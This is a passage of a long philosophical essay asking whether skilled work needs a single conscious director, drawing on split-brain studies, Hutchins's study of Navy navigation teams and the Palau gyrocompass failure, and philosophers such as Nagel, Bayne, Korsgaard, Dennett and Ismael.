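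Computer models help show that access could be enough for chaining mental operations. Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill (2020), in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, built a workspace and a set of specialist processors out of simulated neurons. Information that enters the workspace stays available and can go to whichever processor is next, while other information soon loses its influence. The model can perform three tasks made of different chains of operations, including the kind that Sackur and Dehaene used. Few people would say that it feels anything. If it works roughly as people do, chaining requires a way to hold a result and pass it on, and the experience that accompanies this in humans needs some further explanation.

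Dehaene would reply that nothing further is missing, because the theory treats consciousness as a kind of information processing. In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues report, however, Victor Lamme defends a theory on which signals passing back and forth within the visual system are enough for experience, even if the person can't attend to it or report it. Melanie Boly defends integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects and denies that it is a computation or function. On either view, someone could experience a digit without being able to use it, so the failure to chain operations would not show what experience is for. The sleepwalkers who had experienced something, but could not say what, may have been in a similar position.

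The laboratory evidence therefore favours a modest form of the consciousness claim, limited to access and new series of steps. This form depends on the idea that everything that reaches awareness goes through one limited workspace. Mudrik and colleagues list one finding that would challenge the theory behind this idea, namely a person experiencing two incompatible things at the same moment.

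## Split-brain patients: one agent or two

If anyone can experience two incompatible things at once, it is probably a split-brain patient, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients are also the best test of the claim that intelligence and skilled work require a unifying conscious agent. If each half of the brain can pursue its own ends while the person still gets dressed, holds a conversation and cooks dinner, skilled work may not need such an agent.

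The corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 million or more nerve fibres, connects the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons began cutting it in the early 1940s to stop epileptic seizures from spreading across the brain, and a few still do so when other treatments have failed. Some operations also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, but none cuts the connections deep in the brain.

### A claw and a snow scene

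Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing these patients at Caltech in the 1960s. Whatever a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Sperry and Gazzaniga therefore showed split-brain patients a picture on one side, too briefly for the eyes to move, so that only one hemisphere would see it. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can speak.

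The best-known trial dates from the 1970s, when Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager they called P.S. They showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snow scene on the left at the same time. Then they asked him to choose, from a set of pictures in full view, the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, an answer given by the hemisphere that had not seen the snow scene.

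Touch gives similar results. In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, Michael Miller, a former student of Gazzaniga's, explains that a patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed can't say what it is, but combs his hair if someone tells him to use what is in his hand.

A patient called Joe played a guessing game with himself. Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to tell him to go higher or lower. He eventually reached the right number. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) suggest that Joe may have known the digit all along but had trouble saying it, and that the game may have helped him find the word. If so, the game need not involve one mind helping another, though it looks that way.

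Sperry won a Nobel Prize in 1981 for this research, and many textbooks still teach that a split brain contains two conscious agents, only one of which can talk.

### Getting dressed with two hemispheres

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell that these patients have had the operation. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes people who walk, talk and deal with others normally once they recover from surgery. Their IQ is the same as before, and they don't feel that their field of vision has shrunk or that they have become someone else. One of the surgeons, Joseph Bogen, called this their "social ordinariness".

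Split-brain patients seem to behave normally in everyday life. This is a problem for the textbook view that they have two conscious agents, because a second agent that had lost the ability to speak might be expected to protest. But de Haan and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically observed patients' everyday behaviour in much detail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from the patients, their families and their doctors.

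Split-brain patients usually behave ordinarily, but their hands sometimes conflict. A patient may know what she wants to wear and find that one hand has taken hold of something else. Gazzaniga described an early patient, W.J., whose left hand was good at arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern and whose right hand was very bad at it. When W.J. was supposed to use only his right hand, the left kept coming over to help, and when he could use both, each undid what the other had done. These conflicts occur mostly in the first months after surgery. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* adds that patients don't report a second personality taking over, but think of the hand as a part of their own body that is misbehaving.

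A split-brain patient's hands can work against each other, but usually they don't. Defenders of the unity claim can easily explain the usual case by saying that one agent is still in charge. The experiment with the claw and the shovel is harder for them to explain.

### Pinto's challenge to the textbooks

Yair Pinto and colleagues argued in *Split brain* (2017) that the textbooks were partly wrong. They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Like earlier patients, neither could say whether a picture on the left matched one on the right. But both could tell when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they did much better than chance at reporting its location, tilt and identity. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they felt confident.

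A split-brain patient did better with pictures on the left when he had to match them to other pictures, and better with pictures on the right when he had to match them to words. This would be expected if each hemisphere sees its own half of the world and has its own strengths. But if each hemisphere also controlled its own hand, the hand he used should have mattered too, and it didn't. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. De Haan and colleagues compare this to one person watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

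The evidence comes from only two patients, and one of them, DDV, is unusual. Corballis, Corballis and colleagues found in *Now you see it, now you don't* (2005) that he tends to overlook things on his left, although he also shows several standard signs of disconnection. Pinto said in 2017 that he wanted to repeat the work with more split-brain patients, whose number is falling quickly (University of Amsterdam, *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness*, 2017).

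Gazzaniga's side replied in Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), *Unifying control over the body*. They gave several ways in which two separate systems could produce the same results:

- Cross-cueing. One hemisphere may give the other hints through the body that they share, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face. A patient called LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer the bigger it was. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".
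- Control of the hand on the same side. Either hemisphere can probably manage simple pointing with either hand, so the hemisphere that saw the target may simply have done the pointing.
- Connections deep in the brain. These may carry rough information about where something is, though not much about what it is.

The second possibility explains a trial that once seemed to show two ideas merging. When a patient called JW saw "bow" with one hemisphere and "arrow" with the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and he never drew a hot dog in a bun. Volz and colleagues infer that the hemispheres took turns with the same hand. (Some accounts of the trial leave out the drawing of the dog, which makes the separation look cleaner than it was.)

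Pinto and colleagues answered that patients pointed to a target about as fast with the "wrong" hand as with the right one, which leaves little time for hints. Volz and colleagues said that people who have had a split brain for many years could have become very quick at cross-cueing. They also pointed out that Pinto and colleagues had not reported reaction times for the spoken answers, where a delay would have revealed cross-cueing. In an earlier study, two patients needed 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name a number on the left than on the right.

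If cross-cueing is the explanation, it is worse for the unity claim than the textbook picture was. The textbooks didn't explain how two agents could manage one person's everyday tasks. Volz and colleagues propose that the two systems coordinate by reading each other's signals, with no higher system giving either one instructions. On this account, LB could name the digit because the steps were split between the halves of his brain, with one recognising the digit and the other counting.

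Two experiments also provide positive evidence of two systems in split-brain patients. In one, patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side of the visual field, which people with intact brains could not do. In the other, patients found a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides, as if two people were searching. Spreading the items did not help healthy people. De Haan and colleagues reply that doing two things in parallel doesn't make both of them conscious. A healthy brain runs many processes at once but has one stream of experience.

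### What both sides could agree on

The 2020 review is unusual because Pinto, Volz and several others who had been arguing in print wrote it together. They agree that the split is incomplete. Patients usually can't compare shapes or objects across the midline, but they can see whether a line on the left continues one on the right. They can also see two dots flashed one after the other on opposite sides as a single moving dot. And since patients can detect a flash anywhere, some who told Sperry and Gazzaniga that they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't tell what was there.

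The authors disagreed about consciousness and said that the evidence could not settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They suggested a better test, in which a patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner read the answer from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres often chose differently, it would be hard to maintain that a single agent had made the choice.

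I think this test would provide more evidence about agency than about experience, since two unconscious mechanisms could also conflict. But agency matters more for the unity claim.

### A centimetre of fibres

A new group of patients, treated in Germany, has revived the dispute. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and a fourth, BT, whose had been mostly cut. BT's surgeon had planned a complete cut but stopped about a centimetre short because an artery near the back of the corpus callosum was becoming congested.

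In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same finger on either that hand or the other one. The three patients with a complete cut scored 26 out of 26, 7 out of 8 and 3 out of 4 on the same hand, but only 4 out of 30, 3 out of 8 and 0 out of 3 on the other. BT got all 20 right. He could also count fingers that the experimenter held up on his left and name objects in his left hand. His remaining fibres are in a part of the corpus callosum that researchers associate with vision, so Bekir and colleagues had expected him to fail the tests of touch.

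Bekir and colleagues take the failures of the other three patients as evidence against Pinto. The results on touch do count against him, because these patients could not pass on even the location of a stimulus. The results on vision are harder to compare, because Bekir and colleagues asked how many fingers the patient saw, whereas Pinto's most robust results were about whether something was there and where. There were also very few trials. One patient named three of five objects in his left hand, which they count as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance, though most people would call it a partial success. The three patients were also tested only six months to three years after their operations, which may not have been long enough if people learn to cue themselves.

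Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned a slightly larger group at rest for *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. They compared four patients with a complete cut and two with a partial one against 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025), *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. Activity in the two hemispheres had largely stopped rising and falling together in the four patients with a complete cut, but this coordination looked nearly normal in the two with fibres left, including BT, who had about a tenth of his.

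BT's brain may have rerouted signals in the six years since his surgery, but nobody tested him soon after the operation, so he may never have had any symptoms. Miller goes further and suggests that this small part of the corpus callosum may be all that a unified conscious experience needs. The tests can't show this, because they measure whether information crosses between the hemispheres, which is access at most. Synchronised activity is a poor guide even to access. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the researchers who ran the scans report that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut, although the patients' behaviour showed that the hemispheres were disconnected. They have since scanned eight patients, at rest and watching a film, to find out how seeing and hearing the same things might make disconnected hemispheres look connected.

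BT's case has a more modest lesson for the unity claim. He behaves as one agent and the other three, in these tests, do not. The difference is a thin bundle of fibres in the last centimetre of the corpus callosum, which he still has and they have lost. These fibres carry communication between the hemispheres, and nobody supposes that they contain a director. With enough communication, two hemispheres that could each do a good deal alone behave as one. A defender of the unity claim can say that the fibres allow a director elsewhere to reach both halves of the brain, but then it is odd that the director is so hard to find in people who have lost them.

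### How many minds

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from these patients. In an influential 1971 essay, Thomas Nagel tried to count the minds in a split brain and objected to every answer. The right hemisphere's behavior is too intelligent to be automatic, so the left hemisphere can't contain the only mind. But the patients are too well integrated in ordinary life to have two minds. If they have one mind with contents from both sides, nobody can imagine what it would be like to see the claw and the snow and be unable to put them together. And if the second mind exists only during experiments, flashing a picture on a screen must be enough to create it. Nagel concluded that there is no whole number of minds in a split brain. He thought the idea of a single subject might be less secure in healthy people too, since their unity also depends on how well the parts of their brains work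 together.

Elizabeth Schechter thinks a split-brain patient is two agents but one person. In her view, each hemisphere supports its own thinker, with its own experiences and intentions. She counts the two as one person partly because neither thinks of itself as separate from the other. Each takes the whole body to be its own, and when the left hemisphere says "I", it means the human being. This fits the behaviour of patients who put up with a disobedient hand without suspecting that it belongs to somebody else, and the finding that both hemispheres recognise a photograph of the patient's face as their own.

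Tim Bayne holds that a split-brain patient has one consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. At any moment only one hemisphere contributes to experience, and which one depends on the task. His best evidence comes from an experiment in which Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients a face made from halves of two people's faces. When patients had to name the face, they mostly went by the right half. When they had to find a matching picture, they mostly went by the left half, whichever hand they used. They did not seem to notice that they had seen two people.

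Bayne can't easily dismiss the right hemisphere's performance as unconscious, because he defends a generous test of consciousness. He argues in *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis* that purposeful action is good evidence of experience, even when the creature can't report anything. A monkey that presses one bar for horizontal stripes and another for vertical ones isn't reporting its experiences, but its behaviour is a reason to think it has some. By that standard, a conscious mind guided the hand that picked the shovel. Bayne has to add that, at the same instant, no conscious mind guided the hand that picked the chicken.

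He has better support for his claim that a person's actions and words can disagree without there being two people. He describes unpublished experiments in which healthy people had to press a key very quickly if a certain letter appeared in a display that the experimenter then masked. They often pressed the correct key and, a moment later, apologised for a mistake they hadn't made.

The patients who searched both halves of a display at once, or remembered two sequences, are the hardest to explain on the switching view. Bayne can say that one hemisphere was working unconsciously, but the experiments with masked digits showed that healthy people can do very little with what they don't consciously see, whereas a right hemisphere can hold a pattern in memory and match a picture to a related word. If that counts as access, a split brain has two sets of information, one available to speech and the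 other to little more than a hand. Schechter's view describes this most simply. It is less clear that there are two streams of *experience*, because that inference relies on Bayne's own principle that purposeful action is good evidence of experience.

The theories of consciousness from the last section don't settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious agent or two. Integrated information theory implies two, since each half of the brain is far more tightly connected within itself than to the other. Global workspace theory seems to imply the same, because each hemisphere has frontal areas that could broadcast to the rest of that hemisphere. Victor Lamme's theory allows one mind to contain experiences that are never combined. Studies of the patients can't confirm any of these theories until somebody finds a way to count the conscious agents in a brain.

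### One body that has to act

Christine Korsgaard thinks a person is one agent at any given time because people have to act and each has only one body to act with, whatever is true of their consciousness. In a 1989 paper on personal identity, she imagined the two halves of someone's brain disagreeing about what to do and each sending its own orders to the limbs. The body would try to do two different things and accomplish neither, so the halves must somehow come to an agreement. Korsgaard regards the unity of consciousness as itself largely a matter of being able to coordinate one's activities.

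Split-brain patients support her view surprisingly well. Their hemispheres agree most when the body can do only one thing at a time. Nobody can walk to the shop with one leg and home with the other, and there are no reports of patients who try for long. The fights over clothes and blocks are the stalemates she describes, and they mostly fade after a few months, as one would expect if the hemispheres are under pressure to agree. The hemispheres disagree most in experiments, where one hand can point to a chicken and the other to a shovel without consequence.

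But one body imposes less unity than Korsgaard needs. In 1996, Elizabeth Franz, Gazzaniga and colleagues had split-brain patients draw a different shape with each hand at the same time. When most people try this, the shapes interfere with each other. The patients drew both quite well, although their hands kept the same rhythm. One body can therefore carry out two plans at once, like Bratman's player with his two video games. Nor does having one body guarantee a coherent course of action. The patients with frontal-lobe damage in the errands study had one body and an undivided brain, but could not organize an afternoon's actions into a coherent whole.

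Needing an agreement also doesn't imply needing somebody who makes it. Two people in a canoe have to go in one direction, and they may manage it by discussion, by habit or because one of them is stronger. In Norman and Shallice's model, competition between routines likewise determines what a hand will do without any part deciding. Korsgaard's argument supports unity of agency in the sense that a body's actions have to fit together well enough to get something done, but it gives no reason to expect a single source of intent.

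Korsgaard's second argument is about what deliberating is like. A person torn between two desires doesn't just wait to see which is stronger. It seems to her that she is something over and above the desires and that she chooses between them. Korsgaard thinks that people can't deliberate without taking this point of view, whether or not science finds a separate chooser in the brain.

### Why it feels as if somebody is in charge

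To explain the feeling, Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up a story to account for whatever the person does. He based this on answers like P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed. When he flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient got up to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke. The patient was not lying. His left hemisphere had produced a motive to explain why he was already walking out of the room.

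In a recent example, TJ, one of the new patients, could not arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand. After struggling for a while, she said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly completed most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues admit that this is an anecdote, and blaming her vision was a reasonable guess for someone whose hand had just failed at an easy task.

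If the interpreter exists, it doesn't direct actions, because it becomes active only after they have started. It would explain why people feel that a single agent causes their actions, even when the part of the brain that explains them didn't cause them. This doesn't mean that people's explanations are generally false. The interpreter has much better information in an intact brain than in a split one, and someone who says she went to the kitchen for a Coke usually did go because she was thirsty.

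The AI researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain where the idea of an inner author comes from. He assumes that the brain is always building models to predict what will happen next. A rock in the hand soon stops being surprising. The specks on an untuned television remain unpredictable, but people stop attending to them because they don't matter. A live mouse, however, keeps doing things that are both surprising and worth watching. Byrnes thinks the brain treats this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, a sort of inner force. When the details of a creature's behaviour are surprising but the result is not, the brain models the creature as *wanting* the result. For example, someone may reach for a cup in different ways but always end up drinking.

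A child who has learned to see animals and people in this way then sees her own mind the same way. When an idea appeals to her, plans for achieving it start to come to mind. She can't predict what the plans will be, but they tend to lead to what she wanted. This matches the pattern with the mouse, so her brain concludes that something in her mind wants things and makes them happen. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. People credit it with the desires they approve of and experience the others as urges from outside it. He argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to it, and notes that some people picture their own mind as containing several such selves, or none.

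Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Byrnes's story about the mouse explains equally well why people think that mice want cheese, and mice do want cheese. He also has a separate reason for rejecting the Active Self. He argues that something can be surprising only relative to what an observer can predict. This is a reason to reject a director whose choices have no causes, but not an ordinary mechanism that holds a goal and steers the rest of the brain towards it, such as the supervisory system in Norman and Shallice's model.

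These explanations can take away the impression's value as evidence. If people would feel that they had a single director whether or not they had one, the feeling is no reason to think that they do. Split-brain patients are the best reason to believe that people would feel this way regardless. Their left hand may act on something they can't name, yet they say they feel the same as they did before the operation. They could be right, if Pinto is right, but their answer comes from the hemisphere that can talk.

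## A ship's navigation team: skilled work with no one holding the whole plan

Members of a ship's navigation team pass their results to one another aloud or on paper, so a researcher can record most of the steps. Nobody can listen in this way on the signals that the two halves of a split brain may use to coordinate. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and experienced ocean navigator, recorded navigation teams at work aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the team as a cognitive system and argues that its abilities differ from those of its members.

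### How the team finds its position

Near land, a crew finds out where the ship is by sighting landmarks. If a lighthouse is due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running west from the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. One person usually does all of this alone. But when a ship enters or leaves port, according to Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, there may be more to work out than any one person can manage, and a team takes over. A round of its work goes roughly like this:

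1. The plotter, who works at the chart, chooses three landmarks and names them to the bearing recorder.
2. The recorder passes the names by telephone to two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, and tells them to stand by.
3. The bearing takers aim telescopic sights at the landmarks. When the recorder gives the signal, they read off the direction of each one as a three-digit number of degrees.
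4. The recorder writes the numbers in a log, where the plotter can see them. Another sailor reports the depth of the water.
5. The plotter sets each number on a protractor, draws three lines on the chart and marks the ship's position. He then estimates where the ship will be at the next round, which tells him which landmarks to ask for.

Each person's output cues the next person to act. Unlike the patients who failed their errands, a bearing taker doesn't have to remember when to act, because a voice on the telephone tells him. He also doesn't need to know where the ship is going. Seifert and Hutchins point out that he may think of a bearing as just three digits on a scale, and that only the plotter has to treat it as a direction.

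The plotter doesn't tell the others how to do their jobs from moment to moment, though he is the obvious candidate for a central source of intent. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a set of notes on Hutchins's study, gives the most responsibility to the person who marks the position, and adds that the senior people work close enough to the others to oversee them. But according to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier article by Hutchins, the real division of labour looks very little like the official one, because people keep helping each other.

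They can do so because of how the Navy trains them. A novice starts by taking bearings, then moves on to recording and then plotting, so he learns the jobs in the order that information passes through them. Anyone who receives a wrong number has probably done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins found a surprisingly high rate of error in every team they watched, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of their errors before anyone outside the team could notice.

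The plotting method also helps the team catch errors. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always draws three, which never meet exactly and form a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle gets bigger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong without anyone having set out to check.

Some mistakes take more understanding to correct. At noon on one ship, which was directly west of its harbour, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that going that far would not leave enough time to return by four. If the ship was already an hour from harbour, for example, it could go west for only another hour and a half, because it would need the remaining two and a half hours to get back. To correct the novice, the other sailor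 had to know what the calculation was for and guess how the novice had gone wrong. So somebody on the team has to understand at least part of the purpose, even if the bearing takers can do their jobs without understanding it.

### Losing the gyrocompass

Hutchins was on the bridge of a ship he calls the *Palau* when it returned to San Diego after several days at sea. The ship was making about 10 knots in the narrow channel at the harbour entrance. A junior officer was directing the steering, the navigator was supervising him, and the captain was watching quietly from his chair. Some of the crew were talking about where to have dinner ashore.

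Then the engine room lost steam pressure, and the ship lost propulsion and electrical power. A vessel that size keeps moving for a long way, so the crew had to steer it to somewhere safe to anchor. They had also lost the gyrocompass, an electrically driven instrument that points to true north. When a ship loses its gyrocompass, the magnetic compass becomes its main one, as The Nautical Almanac's *Compasses* explains.

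This made every bearing harder to use. With a working gyrocompass, the bearing taker reads a true bearing, measured clockwise from true north, and the plotter can draw it straight away. Without one, he can read only a relative bearing, measured clockwise from the ship's bow (the definitions are in a US Navy text hosted by ibiblio). To turn one into the other, somebody has to add three more numbers:

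- The compass heading is the direction in which the bow points, according to the magnetic compass.
- Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own iron. It changes with the heading, so the crew look it up in a table.
- Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world, which is printed on the chart.

Navigators add an easterly error and subtract a westerly one. Suppose a bearing taker sees a lighthouse 62 degrees clockwise from the bow. The compass heading is 330 degrees, deviation is 3 degrees west and variation is 14 degrees east. The sum is 62 + 330 − 3 + 14 = 403. A circle has 360 degrees, so the true bearing is 403 − 360 = 43 degrees, a little north of north-east. Leaving out the deviation would give 46 degrees. If the lighthouse was a nautical mile away, the line on the chart would then be off by nearly 100 metres at the ship, which is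 a large error in a narrow channel.

Each bearing combines four numbers, which takes three additions or subtractions, so a set of three bearings takes nine. If the ship stays on the same heading, three of the four numbers are the same for every landmark. Adding them once takes two steps and gives the ship's true heading (341 degrees in this example). Each relative bearing then needs only one more step, for a total of five instead of nine. But the four numbers can be added in any order, by one person or by several, and nobody on the *Palau* had a procedure for dividing up the work.

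Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes how the navigation team on the *Palau* reorganised its work while the ship was still moving. The team went through a rather chaotic series of arrangements, in which both the order of the sums and the people doing them kept changing, and took a few dozen bearings to settle into a stable pattern. The ship was at anchor about 25 minutes after the steam failed. Common sense suggests that a group reorganises either because a designer draws up a plan or because the members think about what they are doing and agree on a better way. Hutchins found that neither fully explained the team's reorganisation.

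Hutchins thought that, in hindsight, the final arrangement was what one would hope for from a good designer. Some of the response came from conscious reflection, but the way the men divided up the thinking came from each of them adjusting to what his own part of the job seemed to demand. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had found the solution before any of its members had, although they may have understood it afterwards.

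For example, one of two men might get into the habit of adding the heading before he passes a bearing on. The other notices and adds only what is missing. The first comes to expect this, so he always stops after the heading. By each making a sensible choice about his own sums, they have created a procedure that neither proposed.

Hutchins's evidence that no one reflected on the whole arrangement is weaker than his evidence for what the men did. He had recordings of what they said and did, but one of them could have thought of the whole arrangement and kept it to himself. Surgeons are often wrong about how much attention they are paying, and an observer has even less evidence. Still, a man who kept the plan to himself couldn't have assigned the others their parts, so they would have had to work those out themselves.

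The case also has limits as a success story. It is one incident on one ship, and the team had trained for years on the tasks they were rearranging. Other people may also have been working out the ship's position. In a discussion of *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a member of a mariners' forum says that on the Navy ships he knew between 1972 and 1987, a second team plotted the position by radar as a check and backup.

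Local adjustment also doesn't always find the best arrangement. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that bearing takers often missed errors they could have recognised by thinking of the numbers as directions. They suggested a display of the full 360 degrees as a reminder. Navigation teams had done this work for a long time without adding one, and it took two people looking at the whole process from outside to propose it.

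### Termites and ships

Dennett thinks that much apparent central control is like the arrangement on the *Palau*. His favourite example is a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds, organises expeditions for food and raids other colonies. Observers have been so impressed that they credited the colony with a group soul. But in *The Origins of Selves*, Dennett (1989) points out that each termite only goes about its own business and responds to the termites around it. None of them has a plan of the mound, including the queen, whom the others protect but don't take orders from.

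Dennett thinks the mind is similar. Many processes in the brain each do their own job, and no inner self supervises them. People talk as if there were one because a person's words and actions tell a fairly consistent story, and anyone who hears it will imagine a single author. He calls this imagined author a "center of narrative gravity". In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares it to a chair's centre of gravity, which is not a physical part of the chair but helps people work out whether the chair will tip over. He thinks the self is likewise a fiction that helps people predict and explain what someone does.

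Dennett still sees a difference between human work and termite work. In a statement reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks like one. The architect Antoni Gaudí planned the church in advance and directed its construction. But his brain was made of billions of neurons, each with less understanding than a termite and with nothing in charge of them. Dennett considers it a puzzle how such a brain could produce a mind that plans like Gaudí's.

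The philosopher Jenann Ismael agrees with Dennett that there is no little person in the head. But in *Saving the Baby* (2006), she argues that the mind is better compared to a ship steering by a map than to a termite colony. She credits Hutchins with developing the ship example as a case of cognition spread over a group. In a colony, each termite responds directly to what it senses. On a ship, information from many places goes onto one chart, which shows the ship's position and its destination. Somebody compares the two, chooses a course and passes it to the crew.

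A crew with a chart may turn left at a lighthouse on one trip and right on the next, depending on where they are going, and can steer for a port that is still far out of sight. A system that reacts directly to the lighthouse will do the same thing every time it sees it. Ismael thinks people similarly keep a running account of themselves and their situation, which guides at least some of what they do.

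Ismael accuses Dennett of describing an odd ship, where the officers update the chart and work out a course, but their orders never reach the crew, who steer by other means. She argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced equipment that uses so many resources if it served no purpose. This argument isn't decisive, because an account of oneself might help in dealing with other people even if it directed nothing. Gazzaniga's patient seems to have produced this kind of account when he said he was going for a Coke. Ismael also admits that she is answering only one side of Dennett's view, since he elsewhere calls the same machinery a control centre. Even in his 1989 paper, he says that a person, like a country, may need an inner figurehead to represent its parts to one another and speak for the whole.

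Ismael and Dennett are each right about part of what happened on the *Palau*. The team steered by a chart throughout, which is why losing the gyrocompass mattered so much. If the men had simply reacted to what they saw, as termites do, they would not have needed true bearings. So Ismael is right about how the ship got to its anchorage. But the chart showed only the ship and the water, and nobody had a comparable picture of the team, showing which man should do each sum. The division of labour came about as Dennett describes.

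The map on Ismael's imaginary ship normally leaves out the calculations that produce it, though she adds in a note that it would need to include them if things broke down. On the *Palau*, those calculations did break down, and the men repaired the division of labour without first having a picture of it. Ismael makes a good case for the value of a map, but a system doesn't always need a map of its own workings to fix them.

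The chart doesn't decide anything, although Ismael calls it the place where information and control come together. It works more like the global workspace, which makes a result available to whichever process can use it next. According to the direction claim, one source has to set the goal, keep track of progress and choose the next step. On the *Palau*, though, the officers decided where to take the ship, the chart recorded its position, and whichever man was ready did the next step in working out a bearing.

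This counts against the strong form of the direction claim, that skilled work always needs a central director when something new happens. The claim should have fit this situation best, because the team's habits had just stopped working, which is when Norman and Shallice's supervisory system is supposed to take control. If the claim were right, somebody should have had to take over and assign the sums, but apparently nobody did.

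### The captain and the conscious crew

A defender of the argument can reply that the *Palau* had a director. The captain had decided to go to San Diego, and everybody on the bridge knew it.

That is true, and it supports part of the direction claim. The men's adjustments were useful only because they all served the same goal, which the men did not have to find for themselves. But deciding to go to San Diego doesn't determine who adds the deviation. Seifert and Hutchins describe a ship's captain as someone who monitors the work rather than doing it. On some ships, an officer called the evaluator has a similar role on the navigation team, staying out of the calculations so that he can watch for mistakes. Such monitoring is valuable, and the captain would presumably have spoken up if he had seen the ship heading for a sandbank. This fits the weaker requirement supported by the evidence on surgeons,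 that a mind be available in case of trouble.

Ismael offers the defender a further reply in a later paper, *On Being Someone* (2014). She distinguishes self-organising systems, such as schools of fish, from self-governing ones, which pool information from their parts and make a decision for the whole. Control in a self-governing system can be very loose. Some company boards manage every detail, while others only check in now and then, and a committee may agree on a plan and then disband, leaving its members to carry it out. So a ship whose officers leave the arithmetic to the men still governs itself. Ismael thinks the self that governs is a point of view built from pooled information, and that looking for it among the parts of the brain is like looking for a corporation in the corridors of its headquarters.

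This preserves the idea of central direction by weakening it. If a committee can disband and still count as directing the work, the direction consists of an agreement that the members keep to, much like Bratman's plan for Saturday's chicken. No single thing has to hold the goal, watch over the work and choose each step. The unity claim then also implies little about what is inside the system, because the parts produce the single point of view by working together. The question of whether a group with such a point of view is an agent in its own right arises more sharply with governments than with ships.

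The other half of the objection is harder to answer, because everyone on the team was conscious and had a frontal lobe. The *Palau* may have managed without a supervisor for the whole calculation only because several people could notice that the old routine had failed and try something else. A team of the errands patients might have gone on waiting for true bearings. The examples of the hired planner and the executor of a will raised the same difficulty.

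Hutchins's study can't remove this difficulty, because every team in it had conscious members. Ismael imagines a ship whose crew are automatons that carry out commands without understanding them, while a computer compares routes and picks the course. The ship would steer using a representation of itself, though nobody aboard would know where it was. But she sets aside doubts about whether a computer could do the officers' part, and her imaginary crew already have their procedures. For a fair comparison with the *Palau*, they would also have to cope with losing the gyrocompass.

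The incident is therefore evidence about how the steps of skilled work can be directed, but it is very little evidence about whether intelligence can exist without consciousness. As far as anyone can tell, the men were paying attention to what they were doing as they read the dials, did the sums and talked to each other. But no one seems to have had the whole arrangement in mind until it was already working.

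## Governments: the Cuban missile crisis and action without a single mind

The men on the *Palau* all wanted the ship safely at anchor. People in a government often disagree about its goals, yet governments still collect taxes and fight wars, so they are a harder test of whether a system needs a single conscious agent to direct it. Politics is also a skill that individuals have, and according to the argument for a directing mind, it is, like surgery, a general procedure applied to a particular field.

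### Political judgement in individuals

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the largest studies of political judgement. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and asked them for predictions inside and outside their own fields. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or getting stronger at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. WNYC Studios reports a total of more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts. The two figures probably describe the same data, since each question produced three ratings.

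The experts did badly. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his main finding was that they were seriously overconfident. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did even worse, but simple algorithms beat the experts. One algorithm simply predicted that recent trends would continue.

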